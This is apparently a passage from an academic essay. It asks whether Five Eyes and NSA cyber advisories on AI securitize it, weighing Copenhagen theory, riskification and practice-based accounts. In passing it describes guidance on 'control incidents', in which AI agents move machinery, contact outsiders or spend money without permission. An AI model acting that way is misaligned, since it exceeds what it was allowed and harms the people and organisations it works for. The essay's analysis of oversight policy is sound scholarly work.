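Some press reports went further than the agencies did. *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, The Decoder's summary of a Guardian article, made it seem that the agencies had warned that models capable of "taking down governments and businesses" were only months away, though the agencies did not write that.

The signatories were the heads of the four allied cyber centers, the NSA's cybersecurity director and CISA's acting director. Gizmodo called them "intelligence chiefs", which overstates their role, since they lead cyber defense organizations. They had plenty of authority to say what hackers might do, but less to ask a country to accept emergency powers, which is usually a job for a president or prime minister.

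The officials wrote mainly about the threat to companies. They mentioned business continuity, market confidence and "long-term value", and described cyber risk as a "core business risk". They also called for a "whole-of-society response" and ended by referring to the protection of "our people", but they did not explain how AI might endanger a whole country.

This makes the warning quite different from the Estonian one. Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that a speaker can securitize a computer network only by connecting it to something larger, such as the state, society or the economy. The Estonians said that an attack on their networks was an attack on their independence, while the Five Eyes officials barely made such a connection.

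**The existential threat.** The officials predicted serious harm but not destruction. They wrote that "breaches will occur", and the worst consequence they described was "major operational and financial crises". Earlier warnings about hacking were often more dramatic. In 1996 the research organization RAND ran an exercise with a scenario of plane and train crashes, power failures at airbases and Russians looting Western banks. Hansen and Nissenbaum called such a chain of disasters "hypersecuritization".

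The June warning has no such scenario. The agencies wrote only of "adversaries" and "malicious actors" without naming any, though Computer Weekly mentioned China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in its report.

The warning was urgent, but people who work in cybersecurity have issued urgent warnings for decades. In a 1991 report, an American board of computer scientists warned that "our luck will soon run out", and the same board subtitled its 2002 report *Pay Now or Pay Later*. The Five Eyes officials may have had better evidence than their predecessors, but their tone alone does not show that they were departing from normal politics.

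The officials addressed their warning to company boards and executives. Wide newspaper coverage shows that people heard the warning, but not that they accepted it. A researcher might check whether they did by comparing companies' security budgets and board minutes from before and after June. Even then, higher security spending would show only that a board accepted that the danger was serious, not that it agreed the government could break its own rules.

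**Measures beyond normal politics.** This is where the warning differs most from the Copenhagen model. The officials recommended five practical steps:

1. Limit unnecessary access to systems, and isolate those that don't need outside connections.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Restrict and regularly review who can use critical systems.
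5. Test plans for responding to a break-in.

They also urged companies to use AI for defense. They admitted that the five steps were "not new, but are now urgent". Reuters found that the statement gave few details and mostly repeated core cybersecurity advice.

The officials did ask leaders to reconsider "long-standing trade-offs". For example, a bank that updates its payment servers every three months to avoid interruptions might start updating them every week. Customers might be unable to transfer money for an hour on Sunday nights, but the bank would only have changed its priorities, without suspending anyone's rights.

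The New Zealand agency's follow-up was also fairly ordinary, and its "call to action" directed readers to the kind of routine advice the agencies already published. NCSC-NZ told organizations to prepare for a significant increase in software flaws and incidents. It planned to study the most advanced models with industry, publish more guidance, and make security part of the government's digital purchasing.

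### The order that asked for more

The order to Anthropic comes closer to an exceptional measure than anything in the warning. Citing national security, the government cut off foreign users from a product the company had just released. The Straits Times considered this striking for a White House that had otherwise tried to loosen oversight of AI.

But the officials who signed the warning did not mention the order or ask the public to support it. The allied signatories had an obvious reason not to, since a ban on all foreign nationals included their own citizens. One day after the warning, NCSC-NZ said it was accessing advanced models but did not name them.

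It is also unclear whether the order went beyond normal politics. Governments have long restricted exports of sensitive technology, and using an existing power lawfully is different from making an emergency exception. The public warning alone is not enough to decide whether this was a complete securitization. A researcher would also need to know which power the administration used, how it justified the order and who accepted that justification.

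### From engineers to executives

The officials who wrote in June also seemed to reject technification when they said that cyber risk "can no longer be treated as a purely technical issue". They wanted boards to take responsibility, because an engineer usually cannot decide to shut down a profitable old system or delay a product to make it safer.

However, moving a decision from the IT department to the boardroom does not open it to the wider public debate that Hansen and Nissenbaum had in mind. Suppose a water company replaces its old control computers and raises prices by 4% to pay for them. The directors may have made a sensible choice, but customers might want to know whether cheaper protections would work. The officials told boards to show leadership but did not discuss how customers or legislators might take part.

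### Hygiene in September

The NSA published *Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene* on September 3, about ten weeks after the warning. NSA (2026) said in its announcement that attackers were using AI to automate break-ins and exploit unpatched systems, weak logins and badly configured equipment. The guide is about attackers' use of AI, unlike the May guide on agents, which covers AI systems that an organization runs itself.

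The NSA ranked the precautions by effectiveness and arranged them in tiers. In Tier 0, an organization looks for gaps in its security and makes common improvements. WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026) lists three of these immediate steps: taking inventory of the network, installing updates, and using a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot steal. Later tiers include dividing the network into segments and monitoring it continuously.

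For example, a small waterworks might first discover 43 devices on its network instead of the 30 it expected. One is a forgotten computer that still controls a pump and has not had an update in six years. The waterworks could update or disconnect it that week. Over the next year, it could separate the pumps from the office network, so that an employee who opened a malicious email would not give an attacker a route to the water supply.

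The September guide's advice overlaps heavily with the June warning. In both, the NSA recommended reducing the number of ways into a network, updating software, strengthening logins and responding quickly to incidents. It based the guide partly on its existing list of ten precautions, NIST frameworks and a Department of War initiative called "Brilliant at the Basics". The NSA warned that the guide did not cover every kind of attack and should not be an organization's only protection.

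There was some public evidence of the danger by then. In August the NSA and other agencies had warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to examine Siemens industrial controllers, according to *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (Jamison, 2026). The agencies again recommended familiar measures: installing updates, keeping the devices off the internet where possible, controlling access and watching for suspicious activity.

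This overlap means that neither the warning nor the guide called on organizations to accept an unusual kind of government power. It does not mean that the agencies were exaggerating, because attackers who use AI to find vulnerabilities faster give everyone more reason to fix them, even if the fixes are the same as before.

The word "hygiene" also suggests a shared duty. An employee with a weak password can let an attacker into a whole company, just as a cook who doesn't wash his hands can make other people ill. Hansen and Nissenbaum noticed the same idea in older medical terms such as "virus" and "infected computer", which present ordinary users as both partners in security and possible sources of danger. They called appeals to such familiar experiences "everyday security practices".

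The guide then spread through ordinary professional channels. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, posted a summary on September 10, and AHE, a health-care association, also posted one. A manager at a waterworks or hospital could therefore receive the NSA's list of priorities during routine work, without hearing any official declare an emergency.

### Which account fits

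The June warning was at most a weak securitizing move under the Copenhagen account. The speakers had authority and described an urgent threat, but they did not clearly present it as existential or ask for exceptional measures, and the audience's response is unknown.

Riskification describes the officials' recommendations better. Old software and unnecessary connections make attacks possible but are not themselves attacks, and the officials wanted companies to reduce these weaknesses and prepare for the break-ins that would still occur. The term does not fit perfectly, because Corry associated riskification with long-term precautions, while the officials stressed that companies might have only months.

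A defender of the Copenhagen account could reply that the officials did not need to ask for exceptional measures because governments had securitized hacking years earlier. In 1998, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated the Pentagon's warnings about hacking as an attempt to securitize it that had little wider effect. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought this had changed by 2009, citing a presidential commission, a national strategy, the prominence of cybersecurity in the Department of Homeland Security, and the NATO center in Estonia. The NSA also has unusual powers to spy and keep secrets, so its officials can warn of a new danger without requesting more powers.

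This argument is reasonable, but it lowers the standard considerably. A government might also create a commission and a national strategy for road safety. If new offices and plans are enough to count as securitization, it becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary policy, which is the distinction that requiring exceptional measures was meant to draw.

The September guide fits the practice-based account better, since security professionals sorted weaknesses into categories, ranked the responses and passed the list to other professionals. The guide also has elements of riskification, because its tiers lead from immediate repairs to permanent monitoring. It involves some technification too, because the NSA ranked precautions by how well they work, while a small hospital might also care about what it would have to give up to pay for them.

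Even so, the published material shows only that people circulated the guide, not that anyone began to treat AI differently. Networks were a security matter long before attackers used AI, and most of the precautions would make sense without it. A hospital that only updated its servers would therefore provide very little evidence about the status of AI. There would be much stronger evidence of securitization through routine if a hospital banned useful AI tools because its managers had come to think of AI mainly as a weapon.

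The effects of the June warning may also take time to appear. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes securitization as changing the situation in which people act. If a government later cited the warning to make secret testing of AI models compulsory, and legislators waived their usual scrutiny because of it, the warning would look much more like the start of a securitization than it does now.

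## Do the advisories securitize AI?

The September hygiene guide was about protecting networks, so it is a poor test of whether routine work has changed the status of AI. The joint guidance on AI systems is a better one. The agencies have spent three years describing what AI is and who should look after it. A scholar in the tradition of Bigo and Huysmans could argue that this work has made AI a security matter without anyone declaring an emergency. The argument has four premises:

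1. The authors are security agencies, and their word carries authority.
2. In their documents, they fix what AI is, what can go wrong with it and who must answer for it.
3. Organizations adopt these categories with little debate.
4. Questions outside the categories lose standing, such as whether a system is fair, what it does to jobs and whom it should serve.

The last premise matters most politically. If a hospital followed every recommendation and kept asking whether its X-ray model was fair, the only change would be a better-protected model.

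Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, made a similar argument about AI companies. They drew on Bigo and Balzacq to study two routines: training a model to give answers people prefer, and using red teams to look for the failures that remain. Neither can guarantee safety, because people's preferences are incomplete and nobody can test every possible question. Spelda and Stritecky argued that performing these routines nevertheless made the companies' safety claims acceptable. As evidence, they pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included red teaming as a way to find harmful abilities.

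They show the limits of the tools well, but they don't show that the routines persuaded the government. Officials may have chosen red teaming because they had nothing better. The companies' routines also reassure people, whereas the agencies mostly warn them. The theory could apply to the joint guidance, but showing that would require evidence about the guidance itself.

### Authority over what?

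The agencies clearly have authority on cybersecurity. If the NSA warns that thieves want model weights, few hospital security chiefs know enough to contradict it. A security chief could also use the NSA's endorsement to win over a finance director who doesn't want to pay for encryption.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of AI, says that security establishments have special powers to classify information, restrict who takes part in strategic programs and control how others understand an issue. The agencies use these powers very little in the joint guidance, which is public.

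Authority on one subject also doesn't automatically extend to another. A hospital with good reason to trust the NSA on storing model weights still has no reason to ask it why a model misses tumors in Black patients. The argument requires the agencies' authority to extend to new subjects, as Bigo thought it had from fighting crime to controlling immigration.

The October 2026 guidance on control incidents shows some sign of this. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) states that such incidents can fall outside "cyber domains", such as when agents move machinery, contact outsiders or spend money without permission. These would once have been problems for a plant engineer, a press office or an accountant. The NSA has now helped define them as one kind of incident, though it worked with a civilian standards body and the definition covers only cases caused by an AI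 agent.

### Defining AI, within limits

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published by NSA and its partners in April 2024, calls AI systems software, describes them as "highly valuable targets for malicious cyber actors", and makes the security chief answerable for protecting them. A manager who read only this paper might well come to see AI as something criminals want to steal.

But the agencies defined "AI systems" only for that document, which they did not write for organizations that merely use AI deployed by others, so "fix" is too strong a word for what they did.

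The agencies have also kept adding to their account of AI. By October 2026 they had described it as software, an asset, a data supply chain, a privileged user and a source of incidents. Because the later descriptions did not replace the earlier ones, the additions are better read as bringing more parts of AI under the care of security staff than as a sign that the agencies have not settled on what AI is.

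A comparison between countries gives the skeptic more support. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms tended to appear within 15 words of each other in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. It concludes that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as part of the infrastructure of society. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability".

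France, Germany and several other EU countries endorsed the November 2023 guidelines, as the American agencies did. If Guo and Zhang are right, the European and American governments did not come to view AI the same way by endorsing the same security document. This is only suggestive, because the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the first joint guidelines could have influenced it.

### Adoption without debate

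The third premise is mostly a guess, because nobody has measured how many organizations use the agencies' categories. Lawyers are certainly passing the categories on to clients, but that doesn't show that the clients use them. Crowell & Moring told clients to expect growing demands for compliance. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) summarized the guide on agents less than three weeks after it came out.

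The requests to add ethics and bias to the British code weaken the claim that nobody objected, but the government's refusal shows how officials can consider a question and refer it elsewhere.

Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, thought that relying on technical experts and industry partnerships could narrow the British debate about AI. Muller listed the 2023 guidelines among the steps that merged AI and cybersecurity in British policy. The paper, a short commentary rather than a study, traces the merger to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which some officials called a "Sputnik moment". If so, public excitement and ministers' reactions came first, and the guidance was partly a result of the change it is said to have caused.

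A lack of debate may also mean that there was nothing to debate. A hospital can encrypt its model weights without harming anyone's interests. The recommended logging of inputs and outputs is a better test of securitization. If nurses use an AI assistant all day, the logs could show a manager how often each nurse asked it for help, and a union might want a say in who reads them. A hospital that introduced the logs with only the security chief's approval would be deciding a labor question as a technical matter.

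### Do other questions lose standing?

The clearest loss of standing for affected people so far came in February 2025, when the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the institute's new scope excluded bias, discrimination and broader harms to society, which left those people with fewer ways to challenge decisions.

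This shows that a move from safety to security can push other questions aside, but it doesn't show that technical guidance caused the move. The British government changed the institute's mandate directly. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI for safety, groups the renaming with the replacement of the US AI Safety Institute and with the themes of international AI summits, which went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It finds that these changes share a direction but have independent causes.

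Research papers show a similar trend. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Research on AI safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook research on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

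Part of this contrast comes from the method. Silva put each paper in a single class and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. A safety paper mainly about discrimination would therefore have counted as ethics. The total number of papers also nearly tripled over the period, so ethics research could have grown and still been overtaken. The figures do show that the fastest-growing part of the field includes little work on race. But they cover academic research, and much of what Silva counted as safety, such as work on aligning and interpreting models, has little to do with the agencies' advice.

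Guo and Zhang's results count against the premise. In their American texts, "right" was linked to about 37% of the other terms in the network and "privacy" to about 35%, nearly as many as "risk", at 39%. Education and employment were the terms most strongly linked to other well-connected terms. Fundamental rights were similarly prominent in the EU texts. These concerns still had official standing, at least on paper. But the American texts included Biden's executive order, which Trump has revoked, so this may have changed.

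Other institutions still handle some of these questions, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. In their guidance on industrial plants and on AI agents, the agencies themselves also questioned whether to deploy AI.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because the agencies' reasons for caution are nearly all about security and reliability. They want a water plant to keep people who can run it without AI, so an operator who can do a jar test may keep her job, but only because the model might fail. If the model became reliable enough, the guidance would give her employer no reason to keep her. Other reasons she might offer, such as 20 years of service or the lack of other work in town, don't belong in a security plan.

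### The same advice for streetlights

The most serious objection to the argument is that the agencies use much the same template for other subjects, including routers, programming languages and city services. If the template securitizes AI, it must securitize those subjects too, and calling it securitization no longer explains anything.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Smart Cities* (2023) is a good comparison. It covers towns that connect services such as traffic lights and wastewater plants to shared networks. The same seven organizations wrote it a year before *Deploying AI Systems Securely*.

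| | Smart cities, April 2023 | AI systems, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Why attackers are interested | "Attractive targets" with large stores of data | "Highly valuable targets" |
| Who the attackers are | States, criminals, activists, terrorists and insiders | Malicious actors of varying skill |
| Worst results described | Disrupted services, injury and death | Stolen data and models, and AI systems turned to malicious ends |
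| Shared precautions | Least privilege, multi-factor authentication, zero trust, checks on suppliers, secure design | The same |
| Who is responsible | Named people for the whole network and for each part | The organization's security chief |
| Precautions particular to the subject | Guarding sensors against vandalism; scrutinizing suppliers from countries linked to cyberattacks | Isolating model weights; filtering out prompt injection; re-evaluating each new version of a model |

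The document on smart cities is the more alarming of the two. The agencies mentioned Russian state hackers, terrorism and loss of life. They also warned that a city relying on AI might find its operations harder to understand, because algorithms would be making decisions instead of people. Five months before the NSA announced the Center, the agencies were already treating AI as a weak point in a network, although it was just one of the technologies they covered, along with sensors and cloud services.

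The agencies told cities to balance efficiency and innovation with cybersecurity, privacy and national security, but the three goals they gave for the AI document a year later all concern security.

A second example strengthens the objection. Programs written in languages such as C can mistakenly access item 11 in a list of ten, and attackers can use such errors to steal data or take control. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) reports that these errors made up about 70% of Microsoft's known vulnerabilities between 2006 and 2018. The agencies urged software companies to move to safer languages, publish their plans, and publicly name the senior staff in charge.

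So security agencies with plenty of authority have said what is wrong with C, what could happen and who must fix it. If companies comply without much argument, and people stop listening to programmers who prefer C for its speed, all four premises are true of C. Even so, few people would learn anything from hearing that C had been securitized.

### A practice theorist's reply

A practice theorist could start by accepting the comparison. Bigo and Huysmans expected security to spread through banal, reusable procedures, and a template is one. *Imaginaries and infrastructures of platform security* (2026) describes a form of security power that, like an online platform, works by connecting local actors. The joint guidance fits this description because the agencies write it, trade associations circulate it, and water utilities and hospitals decide what to do with it.

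However, a theorist who expects to find the template everywhere cannot use its presence in these advisories as evidence. The theorist also has to explain what is different about AI.

One difference is how the technology affects people. Replacing C mostly affects programmers' time and customers' bills. An AI model may rank job applicants or determine whose X-ray a doctor sees first, and those applicants and patients have a claim to fair treatment. The same template therefore leaves out more when the agencies apply it to AI. This argument distinguishes AI well from programming languages but less well from smart cities, where cameras and sensors also affect residents. To be consistent, a theorist who makes it would have to say that the agencies have partly securitized smart cities too.

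The other difference is that the agencies' later AI documents go beyond the template. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page describes the May 2026 guide as covering both threats to agents and "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". The October guidance added the control incident as a category. Neither the smart-city document nor the one on programming languages has a comparable category for a system that does things nobody asked it to do.

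The objection therefore holds against most of the April 2024 guidance. It is weaker against the two 2026 documents, in which security agencies began to classify the behavior of AI itself. But the new category will matter only once organizations treat something differently because of it.

### Where the case is stronger

*Securitising AI* (Seloom, 2025) describes more dramatic ways of treating AI as a security matter than the advisories do. It examines national strategies, surveillance systems and the policing of major events in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and finds that exceptional measures, such as biometric surveillance and predictive policing, had become normal in everyday administration. For example, a government might install face recognition for a two-week tournament and leave it running for years. This is securitization by routine in a strong sense, because people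 live under measures they might once have accepted only in an emergency. Encrypting a hospital's model does not subject its patients to measures of this kind.

In *From Securitization to Securitism*, Sliwinski (2026) worries about threats to human rights and liberal democracy and proposes stronger regulation and renewed democratic control. That worry fits Seloom's cases much better than it fits advice on passwords and backups.

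In American talk of an AI race, politicians and companies use security as a reason to remove rules. The joint guidance instead recommends that companies take more precautions, which may slow them down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when officials equate national security with leadership in AI, they turn choices with several reasonable answers into questions of survival. Its evidence includes speeches by Vice President Vance and submissions from OpenAI and Google to the US government.

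*High vs. Low AGI* predicts that European audiences will be harder to persuade that commercial AI is a threat, partly because European companies have had good experiences in Chinese markets. The paper bases this prediction on theory and does not test it. The practice-based account would add that routine documents can be adopted where speeches meet resistance. For example, the Five Eyes guidelines became the basis of a European standard without anyone having to convince the European public. But the standard covers how to protect AI systems from attack, and a European who rejects American warnings about China could still support it.

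### Managing a risk, or dividing the work

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) offer a better description of how the agencies write. They analyzed 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the media, and sorted them by whether they treated AI as a threat, as a risk, or as a matter of normal politics, in which people weigh its dangers against other things they want. They use "threat" and "risk" much as Corry did.

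Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a large difference between official bodies. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, 10.67% of the coded passages concerned militarization and 3.34% concerned regulation. In Biden's 2023 order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. They suggested that an institution's mandate shapes its language, so security bodies tend to talk about threats. They studied only 25 texts, which they chose themselves, so this is a reasonable hypothesis but not an established pattern.

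The joint guidance doesn't fit the idea of securitization neatly. Most of the agencies that sign it are signals intelligence agencies or parts of them, yet they write mainly in terms of risk, about conditions such as excessive permissions. This may be because they are writing for engineers, who need to know which permissions to remove more than they need warnings about particular countries.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this "risk-based securitization", whereas Corry kept riskification separate from securitization. Whether the guidance securitizes AI is therefore partly a question of vocabulary. The more substantive disagreement is about the effect of routine measures. According to the four premises, they draw AI into the world of security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that administrators can turn exceptional threats into ordinary regulation, and they hope that AI will eventually become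 part of normal politics. They compare the reports that Biden's order required from AI developers to standard practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals. A hospital's yearly check of its AI systems could likewise become as routine as a fire inspection, which people don't regard as making the hospital a security matter.

They also warn that managing AI as a risk can make insecurity seem permanent and may lead people to police themselves. A nurse who knows that the security department reads the logs might stop asking the assistant about a drug she is unsure of.

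The second, simpler rival reading is that security agencies write about security because that is their job, and other bodies deal with fairness, employment and consent. This explains the advisories' limited scope better than the securitization argument does. An agency that wanted to take over the subject of AI would be unlikely to tell most users that its advice was not for them, or to refer readers elsewhere for guidance on bias, as the agencies did in their document on industrial plant.

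But this division of work depends on somebody doing the other part. A small hospital may have a security chief, a list of official precautions and a deadline, but nobody responsible for checking whether its model works equally well for all patients. Fairness would then lose priority by default, even though the agencies did not intend this and each of their documents was sensible.

Riskification explains how the agencies write, and a division of labor explains what they leave out. These two rival readings are compatible, and together they account for most of what the agencies have published. The securitization argument adds a claim about the effect on everyone else, but there is very little evidence for that yet.

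### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test directly whether the guidance displaces fairness checks. Suppose 200 town councils use AI to decide which homes to repair first, and half of them adopt the joint guidance. Beforehand, 40 councils in each group check whether the model treats neighborhoods equally. If only 22 adopters still check a year later, compared with 39 of the others, the guidance has probably displaced some of those checks. If 45 adopters check, that would weaken the argument. Councils that choose to adopt guidance may differ from those that don't, so researchers would also need to ask why any council stopped checking.

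Council minutes and budgets would help answer that. The argument would gain support if councils moved responsibility for AI as a whole, not only its cybersecurity, to the security chief, or if they funded security reviews by canceling fairness reviews. The same researchers could examine what happened when councils adopted the smart-city guidance. If that guidance displaced as many other questions, the problem would lie in how councils handle official checklists and would have little to do with AI.

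A single case could also be revealing. If a tenant complained that the model always put her street last, and the council rejected the complaint because the system had passed its security review, that would be an example of the fourth premise. But the security guidance could also help her. The agencies advise organizations to keep a register of their AI agents, and a council that compiled one might discover a system that nobody had checked for bias. Her complaint would then get a better hearing than it would have without the guidance.
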